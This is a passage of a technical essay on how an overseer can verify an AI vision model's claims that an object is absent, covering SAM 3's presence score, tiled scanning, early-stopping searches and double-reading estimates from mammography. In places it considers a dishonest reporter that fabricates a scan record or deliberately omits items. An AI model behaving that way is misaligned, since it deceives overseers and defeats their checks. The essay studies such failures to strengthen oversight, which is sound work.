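The second model tested, Qwen-VL, showed the same pattern: VCD lowered adversarial accuracy from 82.5% to 79.8%, while VPFC raised it to 84.5%. In a separate test, VCD raised the share of captions with an invented object from 50.2% to 54.8%, and VPFC lowered it to 46.8%. Both models date from 2023, and it's unclear whether current ones face the same trade-off to the same degree. But making any model say "yes" more often will always lower its miss rate, so a lower miss rate after training shows progress only if *r* hasn't also fallen.

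### Building a detector that can answer "none"

Part of the difficulty lies in how researchers have posed the task. A *referring expression* is a phrase that picks out something in a picture, such as "the man in the red coat". In the classical version of the task the phrase always has one target, so a model never has to answer that nothing matches. A generalised version, which Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, describe, adds phrases with several targets and phrases with none. The model must then decide whether the thing is there before it marks anything. (Similar training could teach a video model to reject a question about an event that never happened.)

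SAM 3, a model from Meta, makes that decision in a separate component. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, trained it to take a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and mark every matching object in an image or short video. A detector of this type proposes many candidate objects, by default 200, and scores each one. Locating a candidate is a local task, but recognising it may require clues from the whole image. Carion and colleagues therefore split the score in two:

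p(candidate matches phrase) = p(phrase occurs in image) × p(candidate matches phrase | phrase occurs in image)

All candidates share the first factor, the *presence score*. SAM 3 keeps only candidates whose product is at least 0.5, so the answer is always "none" when the presence score is below 0.5.

SAM 3's training data contain many *hard negatives*, which are phrases for things that aren't in the image but that an earlier version of the model marked anyway. In the main training set, 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs are negative, compared with the 0.4% that Lovenia and colleagues found in older question datasets.

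To measure how well a model decides whether something is present or absent, Carion and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions unrelated to the truth. In a shortened training run, adding the presence component raised it from 0.77 to 0.82. In another, increasing the number of hard negatives from 0 to 30 per image raised it from 0.44 to 0.68. The runs aren't directly comparable, but the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the architecture, which supports the case for training.

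The finished model scores 0.82 and human annotators score 0.94. An overseer can't work out the miss rate from the model's score. On a test with equally many present and absent objects, a coefficient of 0.82 could come from a model that misses 1% of the present objects and raises false alarms in 18% of the empty cases, or from one that misses 18% and raises false alarms in 1%. If the chance that a weapon is present starts at 10%, an answer of "none" lowers it to about 0.1% when it comes from the first model, but only to 2% when it comes from the second.

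### Checking that a list is complete

A model can't learn to mark every bag from pictures in which annotators marked only some of them. The process that produced SAM 3's training data therefore checks each example twice. In *mask verification*, an annotator accepts or rejects each marked object. In *exhaustivity verification*, an annotator looks at the whole image and decides whether anything that fits the phrase is unmarked. If so, a person corrects the example by hand.

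After collecting enough human decisions, Carion and colleagues trained language models that accept images to do both checks. They then tried using one of these verifiers in place of SAM 3's presence score. They gave it an image and a phrase with no objects marked, and asked in effect whether the empty list was complete. An answer of "incomplete" implies that the object is present. This works because saying that something is absent amounts to giving a complete list with no items.

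The replacement raised the coefficient from 0.82 to 0.86. It also raised the main benchmark score from 54.0 to 61.2. That score is the coefficient multiplied by a measure of how well the marked objects match the true ones. Humans score 72.8. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, scored 13.0, so a model that is good at many other things may still be bad at marking everything that fits a phrase and nothing else.

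On new kinds of images, mask verification worked well without further training, but exhaustivity verification needed additional human labels from the new domain. The ability to judge marked objects apparently generalises more easily than the ability to notice unmarked ones.

Three things still separate this from a reporter that lists everything in the hall. First, SAM 3 lists everything that matches a phrase, so somebody has to supply the phrases. Second, separately trying each of the roughly 4 million phrases in Carion and colleagues' data would take about 33 hours at their stated speed of 30 milliseconds per image, or somewhat less if the system reused its encoding of the image. Third, long lists require a very low miss rate. If a reporter finds each bag with 95% probability, independently of the others, it finds all twelve only 54% of the time.

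Training also cannot recover detail that is lost when an image is scaled down before the model processes it. SAM 3 scales its input to 1,008 by 1,008 pixels. The hall photograph is 8,000 pixels wide, so a pistol 80 pixels long would shrink to about ten.

### When the presence decision fails

Liang and colleagues tested whether detectors accept things that are merely plausible. They edited pictures to suggest the wrong answer while keeping the original object, for instance by moving a teddy bear into a snowy landscape. SAM 3 correctly marked the toy when asked for "teddy bear", but it also marked it with high confidence when asked for "polar bear". Their benchmark has 2,146 such cases, and they report that the models they tested often produced accurate outlines for the wrong concept. Context can evidently mislead an image-level decision that uses it, as SAM 3's does.

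The opposite error, answering "none" when the object is present, is worse for an overseer who receives that answer. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that SAM 3's presence score often suppresses objects that another part of the model has located. In a set of pictures that all contain transparent objects, SAM 3 found a match for "glass" in 93% but for "see-through object" in only 1%. The maps of matching pixels that SAM 3 produces before it applies the presence score were about equally good for both phrases.

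SAM 3 returned "none" for the prompt "camouflaged object" on 98% of the pictures in a dataset where every picture contains one. When Wu and colleagues fixed the presence score at 1 and changed nothing else, the overlap between SAM 3's output and the true region rose from 0.01 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with Si and colleagues' spoon, the model had information about where the object was but still reported that it was absent.

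Fixing the score at 1 doesn't solve the problem, because SAM 3 then rarely returns "none" when the concept is absent. Wu and colleagues therefore built UNVEIL, which is trained separately to locate a concept and to check whether it is present. They trained the presence check on images that people had verified did not contain the concept. The table gives their averages for unusual concepts such as shadows, mirrors and camouflaged objects. The last column applies Bayes' rule to those averages.

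| | Answers when the thing is present | Answers "none" when it is absent | Chance that it is present after "none", starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 35.9% | 99.6% | 6.7% |
| SAM 3, presence score fixed at 1 | 90.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Sa2VA-8B, which includes a language model | 99.8% | 14.2% | 0.2% |
| SAM 3, fully retrained on the new tasks | 98.2% | 86.7% | 0.2% |
| UNVEIL, with joint queries | 94.3% | 97.5% | 0.6% |

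The first two columns come from different sets of concepts, so the third is only an illustration, but it shows why high accuracy on absent things can mislead. SAM 3 correctly answers "none" in 99.6% of cases where the thing is absent, but its "none" is the least informative in the table because it also answers "none" in most cases where the thing is present. Sa2VA's "none" is much more informative, but Sa2VA gives that answer so rarely that it would raise a false alarm on most empty halls.

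These results also support the case for training. Retraining with suitable examples cut the share of these concepts that a detector missed from almost two thirds to under 2%. But it also lowered performance on SAM 3's original benchmark, where the coefficient for telling present concepts from absent ones fell from 0.815 to 0.740. UNVEIL avoids this by training copies of some of SAM 3's parts and leaving the original unchanged.

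### A record is about the reporter

The main objection to relying on training is that a record describes the reporter's performance on other photographs. For the suitcase, the overseer could use the record to decide how much to trust the reporter and then check the crop anyway, but for "no weapon present" the overseer has only the record. Better training makes misses rarer, but the overseer still can't detect the ones that remain.

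This also means that a good test record doesn't establish soundness, which has to hold however the reporter behaves. The record only shows how one reporter behaved during the test, so it doesn't apply to a reporter that deliberately leaves things out when it matters.

A defender can answer that this standard is too high. People accept negative results from laboratories and silence from smoke alarms without proof in each case. If the chance of a weapon falls from 10% to 0.6%, that may be enough to act on, depending on how much harm a miss would do. This seems right if the record applies to the case at hand.

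That condition is harder to meet than it looks. An overseer would be badly wrong to apply SAM 3's record for "glass" to "see-through object". Even across the seven parts of SAM 3's own benchmark, the coefficient ranges from 0.70 to 0.90, and Carion and colleagues say that the model struggles with specialised concepts such as aircraft types and with unusual material such as thermal images. The overseer would want a miss rate for the specific kind of object, description and picture, but for rare objects there may not be enough examples to estimate one.

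The test's answer key may also be incomplete. When Carion and colleagues had people annotate videos, those who started from a model's suggestions marked 9% more objects than those who started from the phrase alone. If some of the extra objects were real, a model that missed them would have lost no points on a test based on the shorter lists.

Statistical methods can turn a record into a guarantee about the rate of misses, under assumptions about how similar the new cases are to the old ones, but they don't identify the individual misses. If the record applies and the 0.6% figure is correct, about six of every 1,000 photographs the reporter has cleared contain a weapon, and the overseer has no way of knowing which.

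## The case for scanning every part of the input

"No weapon present" is one claim about 48 million pixels, and a good test record doesn't show which of them the reporter examined this time. Supporters of exhaustive scanning would split it into a separate claim for each tile of the image. Each tile is small enough to be judged by a person, or by a model that the overseer trusts with small pictures. If no tile shows a weapon, and any visible weapon would fit inside at least one tile, the photograph doesn't show a weapon.

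A proof of absence still has to include every tile, but checking them all is sometimes practical. Someone who needs ten seconds per tile can look through 80 tiles in under 14 minutes, and copies of a model can examine all 80 at once.

### The procedure

Engineers have long used this method to find small objects in drone and satellite pictures. Akyon, Altinuc and Temizel (2022), in *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection*, packaged it as SAHI, a program that can run on top of any object detector. A scan of the hall would go as follows:

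1. Choose a tile size.
2. Cut the photograph into tiles that overlap.
3. Ask the same question about every tile.
4. Convert the answers into positions in the whole photograph, and merge reports of the same object.
5. Record every answer, including "nothing here".

The tiles should be small enough to reach the model without being shrunk. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out what commercial services do to large pictures. Recent Claude models shrink an image until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. The hall photograph would arrive about 2,200 pixels wide, and a pistol 80 pixels long would shrink to about 22. OpenAI's default setting would reject the photograph, because the photograph needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A tile of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels gets through both services at full size and is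 almost exactly the size of SAM 3's input.

### How far the tiles must overlap

A pistol that lies across the border between two tiles appears in each only as a fragment, which the model may not recognise. Overlapping tiles solve this if the overlap is wide enough. Suppose that each tile is *T* pixels wide, that the largest object of interest is *s* pixels wide, and that each tile starts *d* pixels to the right of the one before. The distance *d* is the *stride*. An object that starts at position *a* ends at *a* + *s*, so a tile that starts at *t* contains all of it if *t* ≤ *a* and *t* + *T* ≥ *a* + *s*. Together these conditions give

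a − (T − s) ≤ t ≤ a

The tile has to start somewhere in a stretch of length *T* − *s*. Since a tile starts every *d* pixels, one is certain to start in that stretch, wherever the object lies, if

d ≤ T − s

The same rule applies to height. If *T* is 1,000 and *s* is 200, the stride can be at most 800. With a stride of 900, one tile would cover pixels 0 to 1,000 and the next 900 to 1,900, so both would cut off part of an object that spans 850 to 1,050.

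A photograph of width *W* needs (*W* − *T*)/*d* + 1 columns, with the fraction rounded up. For the hall this gives 10 columns and, by the same formula, 8 rows, so 80 tiles again. The last column and row would extend past the edge, so they are shifted inward to fit. Because of the overlaps, the tiles contain 80 million pixels in total, 67% more than the photograph.

The rule also gives the maximum width at which an object is guaranteed to appear whole in at least one tile for a given overlap. Akyon and colleagues overlapped 640-pixel tiles by 25%, so the guarantee covers only objects up to 160 pixels wide. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), which describes a pipeline for industrial inspection, overlaps tiles of the same size by 20%, which lowers the limit to 128 pixels.

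Larger objects require more tiles. If *s* is 500, the stride drops to 500 and the hall needs 165 tiles, and if *s* is 900, it needs 3,621. Scanning smaller copies of the photograph as well takes far fewer tiles, because a large object is still visible when shrunk. A half-size copy needs 20 tiles and catches objects up to 400 pixels wide in the original. A copy at a quarter of the size needs 6 tiles and catches objects up to 800 pixels, and at an eighth the whole photograph fits in one tile. All four scans together take 107 tiles, about a third more than the original 80.

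### Merging the answers

Overlap creates duplicates, since as many as four tiles may show the same bag. To remove them, software first adds each tile's offset to the positions found in it. It then usually applies *non-maximum suppression*, which compares two boxes and deletes the one with the lower confidence score if they overlap too much. The usual measure of overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, with a threshold of 0.5.

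Suppose a bag stretches from pixel 920 to pixel 1,120. The tile that starts at 800 shows the whole bag, but the tile that starts at 0 shows only the first 80 of its 200 pixels. If a model marks the bag in both tiles, the overlap is 80/200 = 0.4, so both boxes survive and the bag is counted twice. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure. Dividing by the area of the smaller box instead would remove the fragment, but it could also remove a small bag standing in front of a large one. Becker and colleagues designed a method that combines the detector's raw outputs before it produces final boxes. An early version merged close neighbours of the same kind, which lowered recall for such objects by 20 to 25 percentage points. A finer grid recovered most of the loss.

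Only merging can delete an object after a model has found it, so the record should keep the boxes from before the merge. A program should also do the counting. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) showed GPT-6.1 an artificial scene with 173 shapes. It listed 173 items, each matching a different shape, but the totals it stated in the same response added up to 188. Across 50 such scenes, its list was exact in 20, and its totals were wrong in 19 of those 20.

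### What the overseer can check

The finished record for the hall might look like this:

| Tile | Left | Top | Right | Bottom | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | No weapon |
| 2 | 800 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,000 | No weapon |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 80 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | No weapon |

An overseer who knows that the photograph measures 8,000 by 6,000 pixels can check that the tiles cover all of it without looking at it. The first column of tiles must start at 0, each later column must start at most 800 pixels after the start of the one before, and the final column must end at 8,000. The rows work the same way. A record that omits tile 57 would fail this check.

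The coordinates don't show that anyone looked at tile 57, or that the answer is right. A dishonest reporter could fill in all 80 rows without looking at anything. To prevent this, the overseer can require trusted software to cut the tiles and pass them to the model. This could also work for a private scan if the software ran at the hospital and only the record left it. But each "no weapon" is still a judgement that could be wrong. Shi and colleagues prove that, in general, outputs alone can't certify which of two reports is more accurate, because different scenes can produce the same outputs. Eighty "no weapon" answers could come from a hall without a weapon or from one where the model missed a pistol.

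Separate answers for each tile are easier to check than a single claim about the whole. An overseer who distrusts the answer for tile 57 can ask for that crop and settle the matter. Checking a random subset of tiles can also support a statistical bound on the error rate.

A search that covers the whole image can still miss objects if it uses the wrong search phrase. *Visual Thinking* (2026) uses SAM 3 to count objects that are hard to find, and has a model suggest new search phrases. Its instructions to that model include the sentence "Spatial pixel coverage does not establish semantic search completeness." For example, SAM 3 could search every tile for "see-through object" and still miss most of the glasses it would have found with "glass".

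### How much scanning helps

Akyon and colleagues tested SAHI on drone photographs with three detectors. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall across all confidence levels. Adding overlapping tiles to a pass over the whole image raised the score from 25.8 to 31.0 for the first detector, from 28.8 to 33.9 for the second, and from 29.4 to 34.7 for the third. (The abstract lists a gain of 6.8 points for the first, but the results table shows 5.2.) Using tiles alone lowered the third detector's score on large objects from 50.0 to 43.6, and combining them with the whole-image pass brought it back to 50.3.

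Becker and colleagues argue that such comparisons overstate the benefit of tiling, because the whole-image pass often runs at a low resolution. On the same collection of drone photographs, which are typically about 1,360 pixels on the long side, a single pass at 2,048 pixels beat a pass at 1,280 pixels plus ordinary tiling by 2.8 to 3.5 points for every detector they could train at the higher resolution. Tiling did help on aerial images several thousand pixels wide, which were too large for their hardware to train on at full size. There, tiles merged by their own method beat the best single pass at 2,048 pixels by 4.3 to 5.6 points. For the one detector whose computation they report in detail, this took about 5.5 times as much computation. The hall photograph is more like these large aerial images than the drone photographs.

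Current vision-language models benefit too. Vohra and Xu asked seven of them 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. For six of the models, they also sent an overview of each photograph with four or nine tiles. Using up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of two Claude and two Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, mostly because OpenAI's service had rejected 215 of the photographs when they were sent whole.

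Avoiding the loss of detail explains only part of the gain; models apparently also find more when each call contains less content. On the 304 questions where Claude received the whole photograph at full size, tiles still added 12.2 points for the smaller Claude model and 5.3 for the larger. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026), a companion to the paper on reporting, tested tiles that put less content into each call while keeping objects at the same apparent size. These tiles raised recall by 0.06 to 0.37, with a significant gain for four of eight models.

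Models don't always signal when they need tiles. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong without them. Without tiles, Claude gave a confident wrong answer to only 5% to 9% of these questions, but Gemini did so for 43% to 48%. They also tried using the size of the photograph to predict whether a detail 16 pixels high would still be readable. For Claude and Gemini, this method almost always led to sending the photograph whole, so it missed most of the gain from tiles.

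These results are good evidence that scanning finds small things that a single look would miss. The overseer would still need a separate test to measure the miss rate for pistols in tiles.

### Searches that stop early

Much recent work tries to avoid a full scan by looking only where the target is likely to be. *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) describes an early version. Its algorithm first uses a model to look for the target in the whole image, and stops if the model finds it with high confidence. Otherwise the model marks likely places, and the algorithm cuts the image into four parts and continues with the most promising one. On the paper's benchmark, successful searches took 4.65 steps on average, compared with 6.62 for the best unguided order. *ZoomEye* (2024) also searches an image as a tree of regions.

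This saves time only when there is something to find. Wu and Xie's algorithm has to examine every part before it reports that the target doesn't exist. If it stopped dividing at parts of 1,000 by 750 pixels, a search of the hall for an absent weapon would take 85 steps (1 + 4 + 16 + 64), whatever the order. People seem to have the same problem. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026), a model of human eye movements, fits data in which people looking for something absent fall back on scanning the whole scene.

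V\* finishes its scan when it finds nothing, but the parts it scans don't overlap, and Wu and Xie acknowledge that it can miss a target on a border between them. When it finds a red suitcase, it stops, so its answer is no evidence about whether there is another one.

Later systems often limit the number of looks. In *InSight-o3* (2025), a searching model returns a box of four zeros if it can't find the target, and it must answer when it reaches its limit of tool calls. "Not found" therefore means only that the model didn't find the target in the places it tried. In an example from *VisualNeedle* (2026) with a partly hidden object, three of four models never zoomed in on a region that contained the whole target. Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *PixelEyes* that models also zoom in on the right region and fail to recognise the target.

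Vohra and Xu's most efficient good method has a similar limitation. The model selects the region it needs, then receives that region at higher resolution together with an overview. This method came within 2.5 points of tiling on Claude and did at least as well on Gemini, with about 40% of the image tokens. But verifying "no weapon present" requires checking every region, so the model has no good way to choose where to zoom.

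*Visual Parallel Search* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full scan. Its main model can call a tool that cuts the image into a grid of between 3 by 3 and 8 by 8 tiles and sends each tile to a separate reader with the same question. Each reader returns the evidence it found, a box, a possible answer and its confidence. The main model then chooses where to zoom in. This raised average accuracy over zooming alone in 14 of 15 comparisons, but used more computation. The gains were larger for small models. On one set of very large images, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 76.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 88.8% to 89.3% for one with 27 billion.

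However, the main model can skip the grid. Tao and colleagues found that rewarding it for correct final answers reduced its average number of tool calls from 2.65 to 2.11 at similar accuracy. Making fewer calls is efficient for answering questions, but it could leave an overseer without a complete record. *DeepScan* (2026) does examine every patch, but it keeps only a fixed number of pieces of evidence, so its output isn't a record of the scan.

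### False alarms add up

If the model wrongly reports a weapon in 1% of harmless tiles, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an empty hall is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55%

To bring this down to 5%, the model would have to make such an error in no more than about one tile in 1,560. The errors probably aren't independent, since whatever confuses the model in one tile may well appear in others. That would make the 55% too high, but the average number of false alarms would still be 0.8 per hall.

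A false alarm comes with a pointer, so the overseer can look at the crop, see an umbrella and dismiss the alarm. Even if the model raised false alarms in 5% of tiles, the overseer would have only four extra crops per hall to check. It therefore makes sense to set the model to report anything remotely like a weapon, if this lowers the miss rate. But even if the overseer correctly dismisses every false alarm, "no weapon" after a scan is hardly better evidence than the same answer from a trained reporter with the same miss rate. Scanning is therefore worthwhile only if the model misses fewer weapons in tiles than in the whole photograph.

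Misses don't accumulate in the same way when the target is a single pistol. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects* shows that splitting an image into tiles lowers recall by at most the uncovered share, plus what merging removes, plus two measured departures from the theory's assumptions. None of these terms grows with the number of tiles.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to drop whatever a second view doesn't confirm. Shi and colleagues compared reports on whole images with reports on four crops, and found that this cut the total number of omissions and fabrications by up to 45.5% in some cases but increased it in others. If both kinds of error are equally bad, dropping items helps only when fewer than half of them are real. If an omission is nine times as bad as a fabrication, it helps only when fewer than one in ten are real, so an overseer who can check crops should usually keep the unconfirmed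 items.

### What the tiles leave out

A tile may show a dark metal shape in somebody's hand but not the open toolbox beside them, which would suggest that the shape is a drill. Vohra and Xu's models received an overview along with the tiles, which helps supply such context. Each reader in Tao and colleagues' system receives only its own tile and the tile's coordinates.

Some claims depend on more than one tile. Checking that "no two people in the hall carry the same bag" may require comparing opposite corners, and 80 tiles form 3,160 pairs. Software could compare written descriptions of the bags instead, but the answer would depend on whether they mention the relevant details. Splitting the input works best for claims like "no weapon", which are true of the whole whenever they are true of every part.

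Even a perfect scan of every tile in a photograph of a hall can show only that no weapon is visible. It can't show that the hall contains no weapon, because a pistol inside a closed suitcase wouldn't appear in any tile.

The work of scanning an image grows with its area. On Claude, 80 tiles would use about 104,000 image tokens, about 22 times the maximum for a single image. The 10-gigapixel sky image mentioned earlier would need more than 15,000 tiles, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce over 150 crops to check. Cutting a recording into clips multiplies the work in the same way.

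Some methods save computation and still scan the whole image. *Adaptive Slicing-Assisted Hyper Inference for Enhanced Small Object Detection in High-Resolution Imagery* (2026) adjusts the tiles to the image's resolution and reports a 20% to 25% gain in speed over SAHI. *ROI-Gated SAHI* (2026) instead avoids slicing regions that look like background. This is reasonable for counting cars, but a small pistol on a bare floor could be in one of those regions. If the reporter skips regions, the record should list them as unexamined, so that the overseer doesn't mistake a guess that a region is background for the result of examining it.

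## The case for a second, independent search

An overseer with nine correct crops of bags can't compute the reporter's recall without knowing how many bags the hall contains. A second search can be used to estimate that number. Another model or a person searches the photograph without seeing the first report, and the overseer compares the two lists. If the lists are nearly identical, both searches probably found nearly everything. If each list contains many items that the other lacks, both searches missed a lot, and some items are probably on neither list.

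The second list is also useful in itself. Anything that appears only there comes with a pointer, so the overseer can check the crop and add the item. (The second searcher does the same job as the first and, unlike an opponent, earns nothing for disagreeing.)

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. The formula is called the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*.

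Let *N* be the unknown number of coats in the hall. The first search finds n₁ of them, the second finds n₂, and *m* coats are on both lists. Suppose the second search is just as likely to find a coat that the first one found as a coat that the first one missed. Then m/n₁, the share of the first list that the second search also found, is an estimate of the second search's recall. Since n₂ is roughly that recall multiplied by *N*,

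n₂ ≈ (m/n₁) · N, which gives N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

If the first search finds 40 coats, the second finds 36, and 32 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 36 / 32 = 45. The two lists together contain 44 different coats, so the overseer should expect that both searches missed about one.

| | Second search found it | Second search missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First search found it | 32 | 8 |
| First search missed it | 4 | 8 × 4 / 32 = 1 (estimate) |

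With 45 coats and recalls of 89% for the first search and 80% for the second, the two lists together miss one coat on average. There is a 36% chance that they miss none and a 26% chance that they miss two or more.

### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The estimate relies on four assumptions:

- The contents stay the same between the searches, which is trivially true of a photograph.
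- Every listed item is real. A shadow that one search lists as a coat makes the estimate too high, but the overseer can remove it after looking at the crop.
- The overseer matches the two lists correctly. Failing to recognise four of the 32 shared coats as the same would raise the estimate from 45 to 51.
- Whether the first search found an item makes no difference to the chance that the second one does.

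The overseer can't check the last assumption from the lists. Suppose the hall also has 15 black coats in an unlit corner, where neither model can make them out. Neither list changes, so the estimate is still 45, even though the hall has 60 coats.

Items don't have to be invisible to cause this error. If the first search finds coat *i* with probability p_i and the second finds it with probability q_i, then for a large number of coats the estimate is roughly

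N / [1 + cov(p, q) / (p̄ · q̄)]

where p̄ and q̄ are the average probabilities and cov(p, q) is their covariance, which is positive if the coats that are hard for one search also tend to be hard for the other. Imagine 100 coats, of which each search finds the easy half with 95% probability and the hard half with 35%. Each list will have about 65 coats, with about 51 in common. The estimate is then about 82, and the two lists together contain about 79. The overseer would conclude that three coats are missing when the true number is 21.

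The covariance is zero if at least one of the searches is equally likely to find each coat. A person who carefully examined a random selection of tiles would nearly meet this condition, because chance would determine which coats they saw.

Showing the first list to the second searcher would create another dependence between the searches. The second searcher may mark more objects this way, as Carion and colleagues' annotators did when they started from a model's suggestions. But the overlap would then partly reflect copying, which would inflate the formula's estimate of recall.

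### When both searches find nothing

If both searches report "no weapon present", then n₁, n₂ and *m* are all zero, and the formula gives 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. Two searches that both missed a pistol would have returned the same reports.

The overseer therefore has to learn the miss rates from somewhere else, and the separate rate for each search isn't enough to show how often both miss the same weapon. If each search misses 10% of weapons and the misses are independent, 1% of weapons get past both. If the searches always fail on the same weapons, 10% get past both, and the second search finds nothing that the first missed.

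If the initial chance of a weapon is 10% and each search misses 10% of weapons, one report of "none" lowers the chance of a weapon to 1.1%, ignoring false alarms. A second "none" lowers it to 0.1% if the misses are independent, but leaves it at 1.1% if both searches miss the same weapons. The overseer therefore needs to know the *joint miss rate*, the share of weapons that both searches miss.

### Planted test items

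One way to measure this is to plant weapons and count how many the searchers find. Airports do so with *threat image projection*, in which software occasionally inserts a stored image of a bomb or other threat into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains that airports can measure screeners' detection rate by recording their decisions on these images.

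An overseer could use the same method without seeing the photograph. Trusted software would paste pistols into copies of it, and of similar photographs, and send them to both searchers. Suppose it plants 200 pistols, each search misses 20, and both miss the same 11. The joint miss rate is 5.5%, well above the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Planted items can also help estimate how many items a list has left out. If a search finds 80% of planted coats and 40 real ones, the hall probably contains about 50 real coats.

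Planting items to measure how often searchers miss them works only if the planted items are about as hard to find as real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some of the images used at airports look artificial, which may undermine the method. A pistol with a visible edge where the software pasted it could be easier to notice than a real one, and the measured miss rate would then be too low. Planting also makes targets more common than usual, which may lower the measured rate further, because searchers tend to miss more when targets are rare.

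The choice of items also matters. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats representing the items screeners need to find, and lists things that affect difficulty, including the angle of view, overlap with other objects and the complexity of the bag. A library can't represent a kind of weapon that nobody has thought of, or every way of hiding one. It is even less clear what to plant to test a claim such as "the report mentions everything relevant".

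Airports have used the method widely, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance* describes the reliability and validity of the resulting data as poorly researched and "not confirmed". Planted items are probably still the most direct test an overseer has, as long as the overseer treats the result as a miss rate only for items like the planted ones.

### Double reading in radiology

Breast-cancer screening programs have tried second searches on a large scale. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, and later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers that both missed.

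von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, studied 54,808 women in Denmark whose mammograms two radiologists had coded independently. Screening led to the diagnosis of 416 cancers. Doctors diagnosed another 162 in the following two years, before the next screening; these are called *interval cancers*. Of the 578 cancers in total, the first reader had flagged 379 and the second 356, so they missed 34% and 38%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 13%. The published counts imply that both missed 144, or 25%.

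However, some of these cancers weren't visible at the time of screening, and these figures include them as shared misses. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, from ecancer, cites estimates suggesting that only 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram.

The two Danish readers flagged 379 and 356 cancers, 301 of them in common, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 379 × 356 / 301 ≈ 448. They flagged 434 different cancers between them, which implies that both missed 14. If 20% to 30% of the interval cancers were visible, that is 32 to 49 cancers. One reader had flagged 18 of the interval cancers before the two jointly decided against it. Assuming those 18 were visible, both readers missed between 14 and 31 visible cancers. The formula's figure of 14 is at the bottom of that range, so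 it was probably too low, but by much less than the raw count of 144 suggests.

A second reader finds cancers that the first misses. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 Dutch examinations in which neither radiologist knew the other's opinion, and the programme called back every woman whom either had flagged. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers added 82, an increase of 13%. The second readers also added 530 false alarms. False alarms are serious for the women concerned, but an overseer of the hall photograph would only have to look at some extra crops. Coolen and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which second readers found more cancers when they didn't know the first reader's opinion, again with more false alarms.

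The choice of second reader makes a difference. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists formed 28 pairs, and double reading raised the average share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%. If the readers' misses had been independent, the share would have risen to about 87%, though part of the gap again comes from cancers that nobody could see. The two breast specialists among the eight found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader noticed.

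A very different searcher might miss different things. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested this on 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the results of an AI system that analysed it separately. The radiologists found 105 cancers and the software found 102. Both found 92 of the same cancers, so together they found 115.

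Nine of the ten cancers that only the software found were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly. Four of the 13 that it missed were *triple-negative* cancers, which tend to be aggressive. The software also found 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, compared with 7 of 14 for the average radiologist. This is good evidence that the software and the radiologists miss different things. But Lehnen and colleagues counted only cancers that at least one of the three searches found, and they had no third radiologist, who might also have found additional cancers. The formula gives an estimate, based on the overlap, of only one or two cancers missed by all three searches. That estimate would be too low if some cancers are hard for both people and software to find.

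In practice, the advantage of replacing one of two radiologists with software seems modest. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Swedish trial in which one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. In a larger Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading. This supports using AI in screening, but it doesn't show how independent the software's misses are of the radiologists', because the software decided which examinations got a second reader and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

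### Do AI models miss the same things?

Most studies of correlated errors between models use multiple-choice questions in text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on one set of about 12,000 questions and 71 models on another of about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models.

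An overseer needs to know how often two models both miss a weapon, and these percentages don't measure that. When a weapon is present, the only wrong answer is "none", so two models that are both wrong always agree.

Still, Kim and colleagues' results show how easily an overseer's second search could repeat the errors of the first. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

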